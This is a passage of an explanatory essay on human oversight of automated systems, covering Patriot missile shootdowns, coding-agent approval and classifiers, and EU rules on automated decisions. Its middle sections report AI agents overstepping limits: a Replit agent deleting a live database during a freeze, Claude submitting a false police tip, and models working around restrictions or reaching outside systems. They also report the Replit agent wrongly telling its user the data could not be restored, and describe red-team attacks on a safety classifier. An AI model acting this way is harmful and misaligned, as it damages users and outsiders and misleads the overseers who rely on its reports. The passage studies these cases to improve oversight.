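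The panel recommended giving operators more control, fixing the identification system and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time. Giving operators more control would be difficult in those conditions, because the extra checks that protect friendly aircraft take time that a crew may need to stop missiles.

### Hawley's account of the human causes

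In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

The shootdowns have been traced to decisions made years earlier. Designers had followed the pattern Bainbridge described, leaving people the tasks they had not automated without testing whether people could do them. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Units taught their crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army also put inexperienced soldiers in key positions, and had shortened their training after 1991.

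That training consisted largely of what the Army's inquiry called "rote drills". Crews became good at routines and were certified on that basis, but had little practice at judging whether the computer was right, which led to automation bias. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

The British and American inquiries also criticised the training. Their agreement matters because Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in 1992 and might have been inclined to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. It is harder to say how much the training contributed, because the British inquiry found that a reply from the Tornado's transponder would have prevented the shootdown, whatever the crew's skill.

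### What the Army changed

Hawley's team made two main recommendations. The Army should redesign Patriot's controls and command arrangements so that soldiers really make the firing decisions, and it should develop much more expert crews. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) sets out how to train them. Crews would first master normal situations, then practise on ambiguous ones with surprises. Instructors would explain why each decision was right or wrong and keep writing new scenarios, because trainees start to recognise one after about three uses. Specialists told the researchers that the Army's entry-level certificate amounted to a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares suggest that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to reach a basic level of expertise. That figure comes from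 general research on learning, not from measurements of Patriot crews.

The Army accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight of firing decisions, updated the software, and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications using incidents like those of 2003. The Air Force took over the authority to approve Patriot shots, and still had it when Hawley wrote in 2017. Requiring its approval protects friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a battery to ask permission. Hawley also found that training was not much longer than before, and that soldiers still changed jobs before becoming proficient.

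In a 2006 test of the new software, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often, according to Hawley. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that some operators needed more expertise to use the software than the Army's training standard provided. In 2011 the office still listed better Patriot training among its unmet recommendations. In 2013 it found that training remained inadequate for complex engagements. The Army had added to the problem by transferring many of the test unit's experienced operators before the test.

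These tests show that the training problem persisted, but they provide little evidence of whether Hawley's remedy works, because the Army never fully tried it. Poorly trained test crews also make it hard to judge the software, since nobody can tell whether the crew or the software caused a mistake.

According to Hawley, one reason for the slow progress is that when a test reveals a fault in the training, the evaluators can inform the commands responsible but cannot require a plan to fix it. The programme's manager does have to produce such a plan for faults in the equipment.

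### Does supervising take more expertise than doing?

Hawley calls it a myth that more automation reduces the need for human expertise. Operators of a highly automated weapon must understand the tactical situation, as their predecessors did, but also how the computer reaches its conclusions and what might cause it to make errors. They also get less practice. The test office's finding about the 2006 software supports him, as does the Navy's research after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. That research found that good decisions depended on awareness of the situation, which in turn depended on deep technical and tactical knowledge.

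But nobody appears to have compared the expertise needed for Patriot and for the more manual Hawk system it followed. Other cases show that automation can make a job easier. The staff who photograph eyes for IDx-DR need far less skill than an eye specialist because they do not have to judge the software's answer. Hawley's claim is most convincing where a person has to catch the machine's mistakes quickly and with incomplete information.

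Expertise has limits even there. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not use information they never received, and the 2010 review described earlier found that experts become complacent too. Hawley now doubts that anyone can reliably supervise a complex automated system, and is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean.

Leaving the decision to people does not guarantee a better one either. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired on two American fighter jets over the Red Sea and destroyed one. Investigators blamed the commanding officer's "low situational awareness", which his team could not help him correct, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

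### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders may exercise this judgment beforehand by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon, so a person need not approve each attack.

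The directive also requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and retesting after significant changes to the system. Operators need training, controls they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching autonomous functions on and off. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks do not need this approval, but they must meet the other requirements.

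Patriot's history suggests that the testing and training rules matter more than the phrase about judgment. Hawley writes that officials had long treated an earlier requirement for "positive human control" as met by little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The word "appropriate" could become just as meaningless unless someone specifies what the operator must know, how much time they need and what happens if a crew fails the test.

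### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using, were in a contract dispute over these limits. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He left open the possibility of such weapons in the future and offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

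The Pentagon replied that the law and its own policies already set limits, and that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for companies that might expose the military to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not companies, should set military policy. But the department can rewrite Directive 3000.09 by itself, while it needs the other party's agreement to change a contract. A developer may also know more than its customer about how a model fails. That supports giving developers a say on reliability, a narrower role than deciding which weapons are acceptable.

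### The UN talks and the case for a ban

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. A group of government experts there had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a treaty review conference in November 2026. Its draft would prohibit weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war and regulate the rest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but the United States and Russia have opposed one. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

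Supporters of a ban argue that no machine should decide to kill a person, and that it may be unclear who is responsible when a machine kills the wrong person. Wood and Rebera do not call for a ban, but they point out that a system may correctly identify an enemy soldier and still miss a moral reason not to attack. Users of an opaque AI model may also be unable to set safe limits, because they cannot foresee which mistakes it will make.

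Opponents of a ban argue that existing law already covers these weapons and that some of them save lives. A ban on every weapon that fires without human approval would include Patriot's automatic mode, which may be the only way to stop a saturation attack. It would also be hard to verify. Patriot crews change modes with a switch, so an inspector could not tell from the equipment whether a person would approve each shot in a war.

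A narrower ban could prohibit weapons that target people but allow those that target incoming missiles. This would preserve the best-justified use of automation, but it would not have protected the three airmen who died in 2003, because Patriot was aiming at what its computer had classified as missiles. Countries adopting it would still need working identification systems, shared information and crews able to recognise a false target.

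## Software agents that act without approval

Patriot missile crews can switch between approving each shot and letting the system fire unless they stop it. Software developers now make a similar choice about coding agents, programs in which a language model writes and changes software. Anthropic reports that users of its agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The stakes are usually lower than with missiles because developers can undo most changes to code, but an agent with too much access can delete a company's data in seconds.

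A coding agent works in a loop. Suppose a developer asks it to fix an online shop that charges the wrong tax. The model requests a search of the shop's files, and the program around the model runs the search and returns the result. The model then requests the next step, such as opening a file, changing a line or running the tests, and the loop continues until the tests pass or the model needs an answer from the developer. Since the program carries out every step, it can hold any step until someone approves it.

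| Where approval sits | What the developer reviews | What can go wrong before the review |
|---|---|---|
| Before every command or edit | One step at a time, often dozens or hundreds a day | Very little |
| Before risky steps only | The steps that a filter stops | Any harmful step that the filter lets through |
| After the finished change | The whole change, before it joins the shared code | Anything the agent's access allows, such as deleting files or sending data out |

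In the last arrangement, the agent has full autonomy over its steps, but a person still decides whether to use the result.

### How approval becomes a habit

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, the loss of attention that Mitchell and colleagues also warn about. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone does not prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, so they do object when a request is easy to judge.

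Anthropic tested people's vigilance by hiring 1,053 professional testers to work on code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. They may have cared less than they would about their own projects, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

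Mitchell and colleagues attribute the habit to the user having to finish a task and guard against the agent's mistakes at the same time. Guarding against mistakes requires slow, deliberate thought, but routine decisions encourage fast, automatic thought, and people do not easily switch between the two mid-task. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on the shortcuts that experienced developers take, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

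By June 2026, about half of the people who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off.

### Filters and isolated environments

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode". A program called a classifier checks each action and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's project. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

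In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so also having a person approve every command would have raised the total to just 943, or 89.6%. People who saw only the few commands that the classifier escalates might do better, since the testers were most alert early in a session. The experiment measured only dangerous commands, so it cannot show how often the classifier blocks safe ones.

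The evidence from real work is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Two outside companies tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the models in auto mode. Only about 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without these safeguards, so the models' own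 resistance explains most of that result.

An isolated environment, or sandbox, restricts which files and networks the agent can reach, so a harmful command damages only a copy that the developer can throw away. Unlike a classifier, it does not depend on detecting that the command is harmful. However, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do. A sandbox is better for tasks that need no outside access, while a classifier is more useful when the agent has to work with real systems.

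### How experienced users supervise agents

In February 2026, before auto mode became the default, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reported how people were supervising agents. The researchers analysed Claude Code sessions and, separately, 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified much of the data because privacy rules prevented staff from reading it. In the table, a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

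| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concluded that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That would be a sensible change, but the figures behind this conclusion could have other causes.

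Part of the rise in interruptions comes from the switch to automatic approval. Users who approve each step can correct the agent when it asks, so they seldom need to interrupt. The switch probably does not explain the whole rise. If it did, each mode would have a fixed interruption rate. Assuming turns were divided between the modes in the same way as sessions, users would have to interrupt about 21% of automatically approved turns and only 1% of the others to produce these figures.

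Experienced users may also give the agent harder or longer tasks, which offer more occasions to interrupt. Users interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 14% came from users who had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Many interruptions therefore do not show that the user was watching for mistakes.

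The people in the experienced group are unusual too. The data on approvals covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent or had a bad experience with it had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number. Following the same users over time would show whether individuals become less cautious or the cautious ones leave.

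The figures also cannot rule out complacency, because they do not include the number of harmful actions users missed. A user who watches a reliable agent closely and one who has stopped watching may interrupt equally often. The later experiment suggests that users lose little protection when they stop approving each command, because they were catching few dangerous ones anyway. If so, their safety depends more on what the agent can access than on their attention.

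Most of what agents do is harmless. Only 0.8% of actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. People were less involved in more complex work. They had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

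### Where developers would stop

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers what role they wanted AI to play in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Of the 8,000 developers they emailed, 1,193 replied and 448 gave usable answers. Three language models sorted 1,535 answers about specific tasks into five levels by majority vote, and two researchers checked a sample by hand.

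At level 1, AI has no role. At level 2 it makes suggestions, and at level 3 it produces work that takes effect only after the developer approves. At level 4 the AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it, and at level 5 it acts alone. In 74% of the answers, developers went no higher than level 3. In the other 26%, they let AI decide and act without prior approval (10% at level 4 and 16% at level 5).

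| Type of work | Median level accepted | Odds of accepting a higher level, compared with development |
|---|---|---|
| Development, such as coding and fixing bugs | 3 | 1 |
| Quality and risk, such as testing and security checks | 3 | 1.67 |
| Infrastructure and operations | 3 | 0.79 (no clear difference) |
| Design and planning | 2 | 0.42 |
| Learning, documentation, communication and mentoring | 2 | 0.33 |

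Developers were happiest to hand over routine checks, such as generating tests and scanning for security flaws. They kept design decisions for themselves because a wrong one can derail a project and is hard to reverse. Many thought mentoring should stay entirely human.

Feeling accountable for a task made developers less willing to let AI produce the work at all. One wrote of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it". Their willingness to let AI decide without their approval depended on other factors. It was lower among developers who identified strongly with the task and higher among those who found it mentally demanding, had more AI experience or tolerated more risk. Years of software experience made no clear difference.

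These factors and the type of work together explained only about 7% of the variation in accepted levels. Unmeasured differences between individuals explained much more. The sample also came from one company that strongly promotes AI, and developers with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a particular team will accept.

Developers' behaviour seems more permissive than these stated limits. Most survey answers required approval, yet experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically in over 40% of their sessions. Some of the difference comes from comparing different people and tasks, and the two measures also concern different decisions. A developer can let an agent run every command unattended and still read the finished change before accepting it, which fits level 3.

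Whether the two conflict depends on how well developers read that finished change. If they accept it because the tests pass, as research cited by Mitchell and colleagues suggests many do, they are working closer to level 4 than they say. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest holding developers accountable for how they reviewed the work as well as for the product, which would at least make careless approval visible.

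### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing, but it ran a command that deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

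The freeze failed because it was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent could still delete live data. Read-only access during the freeze would have prevented the loss, and so would a separate development copy of the database, which is standard practice among professional developers. An approval request might have helped, but the experiment with the testers suggests a tired user could easily have clicked through it.

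The backup made the loss temporary rather than permanent, but only because Lemkin did not accept the agent's statement about the backup. Users need to know only where the backups are and how to restore one, and they need to check an agent's account of its actions against the system itself. Replit sells its agent partly to people who have never run a database, so it could not expect every user to know this. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development and live databases automatically.

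Anthropic's account of auto mode describes similar mistakes that the classifier stopped inside the company. In one, the agent tried to stop processes across a large computing cluster, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public site instead. The second case shows a difficulty with blocking single actions. Developers want an agent to try another method when one fails, but the next method may be worse.

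### Mistakes found months later

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was testing whether its model Claude Haiku 4.5 could invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police and asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a false tip. The site marked it as spam, and no investigator received it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions protects only against the mistakes its writers thought of. Blocking all submissions to outside sites, except those on an approved list, would have prevented the false tip even if nobody had foreseen it.

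Nobody noticed the false tip until Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, more than two months after the test, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)), 81 days after the test, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

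The tip was one of several cases described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some involved government websites. In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server, worked around a restriction to reach protected data, or got around limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. It described most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that when the model could not complete a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

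Anthropic notified the agencies involved and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches these actions. Blocking access means that Anthropic no longer relies on the model to follow an instruction, but it makes the tests less realistic, and the block has to work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

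Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 records of tests and missed a case from January 2026. Staff came across it in August while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. No team of people could read that many, so large-scale checking after the fact also depends on AI.

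Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards works well for code, because a developer can reverse a bad change. It is much less effective for anything an agent sends to an outsider. If a detective had received the false tip and spent time on it, even a perfect audit in September could not have recovered that time.

### Which tasks have a reliable check

Agents can now complete long tasks. Anthropic's February study cited a METR estimate that one of Anthropic's models could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

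A 50% success rate would be unacceptable in most of the cases described earlier, but in software an automatic check can discard many of the failures. The table shows what share of the accepted work would still be faulty, assuming the check never rejects sound work.

| | Check catches 60% of faulty work | Check catches 95% of faulty work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeds 50% of the time | 29% | 4.8% |
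| Agent succeeds 90% of the time | 4.3% | 0.6% |

A mediocre agent with a strong check on its work does about as well as a good agent with a weak one. The quality of the check therefore matters as much as the agent's ability when operators decide whether to let it work alone.

The case for autonomy is strongest where the agent works in an isolated copy, a computer can test the result and a developer can easily discard it. Writing tests, reproducing a reported bug, tidying code that already has thorough tests and searching a copy of a program for security flaws can all meet these conditions. Ghanem reports that the systems in the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge searched for flaws without human help, at an average cost of about $152 per task, and repaired 11 of the 18 previously unknown flaws they found.

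Companies that use auto mode often have a person review the work at the end. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents run experiments overnight and engineers review the finished changes in the morning. At Adobe, agents build and check web pages in the same way. The agent can take hundreds of small steps without approval, while a person makes the one decision that affects customers.

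Passing tests is poor evidence that code is secure, because an attacker looks for inputs that nobody thought to test. Ghanem cites an analysis that found vulnerabilities in at least 62% of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models. The models made broadly the same kinds of error, so a model reviewing another's code may miss many of the errors. Today's models may write safer code, but Ghanem also cites evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

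Changes to live systems lack a reliable check because a test on a copy may not reveal what happens with real data and real users. Anthropic still recommends that people review such changes when the stakes are high. An agent should also need approval to contact outsiders or to delete live data that has no tested backup, since neither the agent nor the developer can undo these actions.

No automatic check can establish whether the developer asked for the right thing. If the developer of the online shop misunderstood the tax law, the agent can write code that follows the request exactly, along with tests that check for the wrong amount. Someone who knows what the shop should charge has to catch the mistake. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that junior developers build this judgement by doing the routine work that is easiest to hand over. Researchers have begun to run experiments on whether AI help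 slows their learning.

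## European law on automated decisions and competent oversight

Someone refused a loan because of a computer's score cannot simply undo the refusal, but two European Union laws offer some protection. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions made without human involvement, whether or not the software is AI. The AI Act of 2024 requires competent human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but this requirement does not apply yet.

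### A refused loan

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that rates consumers' creditworthiness. SCHUFA calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as those people did.

OQ asked SCHUFA to let her see her data and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its customers, such as lenders, made the actual decisions.

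In October 2018 she complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU answered in *Case C‑634/21* (2023).

### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU treats this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects.

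An organisation may still automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same protections. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

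A bank can therefore sometimes refuse a loan without a person making or supervising the decision, as long as the applicant can have a person intervene afterwards. It might also try to avoid the prohibition by having an employee confirm every result. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token gesture does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

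### When the score is the decision

The CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied information, but the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the CJEU's conclusion depends on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave.

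The CJEU was also trying to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender usually could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

The ruling makes it harder for a lender to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on an automated decision, but it leaves open how heavily the lender must rely on a score for the article to apply. A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores may mean that loan officers defer to the score, or that these applicants are usually poor risks. A lender could make a better case that its officers use their own judgment by showing that they sometimes find other evidence and lend despite a low score.

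The ruling also splits the remedy. A SCHUFA employee can correct a wrong entry but cannot grant the loan, while the lender can grant it but may not know what lowered the score. Two later rules help with this:

- **Explanation.** In 2025 the CJEU ruled on an Austrian mobile phone operator that had refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision. It has to cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data, in a passage quoted by datenschutz notizen. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed details to a regulator or court, which decides what to disclose. SCHUFA's broad outline would probably not be enough today.
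- **Review by the lender.** A 2023 directive on consumer credit, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets applicants ask the lender for an explanation and a human review whenever its credit check involves automated processing. It does not matter whether the process was fully automated.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The left-hand column below summarises the abilities listed in the European Commission's *Article 14*, and the right-hand column gives invented examples for a bank.

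| What overseers must be able to do | Example for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect faults | Knows that the score is less reliable for people with a short credit history |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Assesses some applications before looking at the score |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows what rate of missed payments a score stands for |
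| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Can approve a loan despite a low score |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Can switch all applications to manual review |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that the people overseeing a system understand it and have the power to act on that understanding. It does not require a person to approve each loan. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

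The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case.

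Article 26 does not require anything like the examinations, supervised hours and requalification that nuclear operators face. One detailed standard would hardly suit every system the Act covers, from credit scoring to border control. But without any standard, a bank can easily claim that its staff are competent, and a regulator will struggle to prove otherwise.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, similarly criticizes the law for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can warn loan officers not to defer to the score, but the bank decides how much time they have for each application. Regulators could interpret Article 26's requirement of "necessary support" to include enough time for review.

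### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 4 of the AI Act, which applies to ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones, originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, weakened this duty.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, requires organisations to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the new duty as supporting "a sufficient level" of literacy, but those words are not in the new article.

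According to the preamble to the Omnibus, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Commission had proposed removing the direct duty on companies altogether, but the European Parliament refused.

The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but it left their wording unchanged. It also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which could clarify what counts as competence. The table shows the position in December 2026.

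| Rule | Who must comply | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations making automated decisions | Now |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI | Now, in the weaker form |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for uses such as credit and hiring | Providers (14) and deployers (26) of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Providers (14) and deployers (26) of high-risk systems | From 2 August 2028 |

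For now, the weakened Article 4 is the only part of the AI Act that requires a bank to prepare its loan officers. The bank might meet this requirement with a general course on AI that doesn't teach them when their own scoring system fails.

The high-risk rules do not apply to a system that a company put on the market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Further copies of the same model are also exempt. A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring system for years without meeting Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

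The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a high-risk decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies only where other EU law does not provide this right, so it would mostly help people whose cases a human decided with AI assistance. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, though not Article 86 itself, so it is doubtful that a loan applicant could rely on the article before December 2027.

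### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws of this kind wrongly assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do what most of them require. Reviewers struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and telling them to use their discretion does not solve this.

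Green also argues that the requirement can do harm. An agency may defend a flawed algorithm by saying that a person always makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the agency or the supplier. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency was allowed to go ahead.

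Green wrote about governments, but the demand for evidence applies equally well to banks, even though public approval of every bank's scoring system would be impractical. Articles 14 and 26 require overseers to have certain abilities, but neither explicitly requires anyone to measure how many of the system's errors those overseers catch.

### Do overseers prevent discrimination?

In an experiment on human oversight, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from a generic AI that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination.

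Automation bias may not be the main explanation. In an earlier account of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2024), a research group within the European Commission, reported that participants "largely ignored AI advice". The problem seems to be that they did not distinguish good advice from bad. Training a bank's staff to be more sceptical might therefore lead them to overrule the AI more often without making their decisions fairer.

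The earlier formula for human review implies that a reviewer who overrules correct and incorrect outputs equally often reduces errors only when the system is wrong more than half the time. The experiment does not prove that reviewers do this, because it compared two systems rather than individual right and wrong recommendations.

The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. A bank that wants to lend fairly should therefore correct its scoring system first, then check the final decisions, because its staff may add their own bias.

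### What a person can add after a refusal

Besides catching errors, a reviewer can explain a refusal, hear an appeal and answer for the result. These functions do not depend on noticing a bad recommendation among hundreds of good ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

In an appeal, unlike in routine oversight, the applicant may also give the reviewer new information. OQ, for instance, said that some of SCHUFA's entries about her were wrong. A loan officer who sees only the score cannot know this, but could ask for proof after hearing from her. HIIG, a German research institute, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

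People who appeal are also more likely than others to have been wrongly refused. Suppose 2% of all refusals are wrong, but 20% of contested refusals are. The imaginary reviewer from the earlier example catches half the errors and wrongly reverses 2% of correct decisions. Reviewing every refusal, they would raise the error rate above 2%, but reviewing only contested refusals, they would reduce the rate among those from 20% to 11.6%.

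However, appeals are a weak defence against discrimination. An applicant sees only their own refusal and cannot tell whether the bank approved similar people of another sex or ethnic origin. Finding out requires comparing decisions across many applicants. Appeals also depend on people knowing their rights and having the time to use them, and OQ's case took years.

### Britain's looser rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Organisations may now let software make significant decisions alone on most legal grounds, including their own legitimate interests. Decisions that use sensitive data remain tightly restricted.

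The person affected must still receive information about the decision and be able to respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. British law treats a decision as fully automated if it was made without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that means. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, because it came after Britain had left the EU.

The change may make little difference to lenders, which could often already rely on the contract exception. It matters more to organisations that would have struggled to show that automation was necessary for a contract. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower change, clarifying that the contract exception can apply even if a person could have made the decision.

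Britain has kept human review after the decision, when a reviewer is most likely to have new information. But it has dropped much of the requirement to justify automation beforehand, when Green wants more scrutiny. As a result, errors that applicants cannot see, such as discrimination, will be found only if the organisation or a regulator looks for them.

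## Experiments on the skills of people who supervise AI

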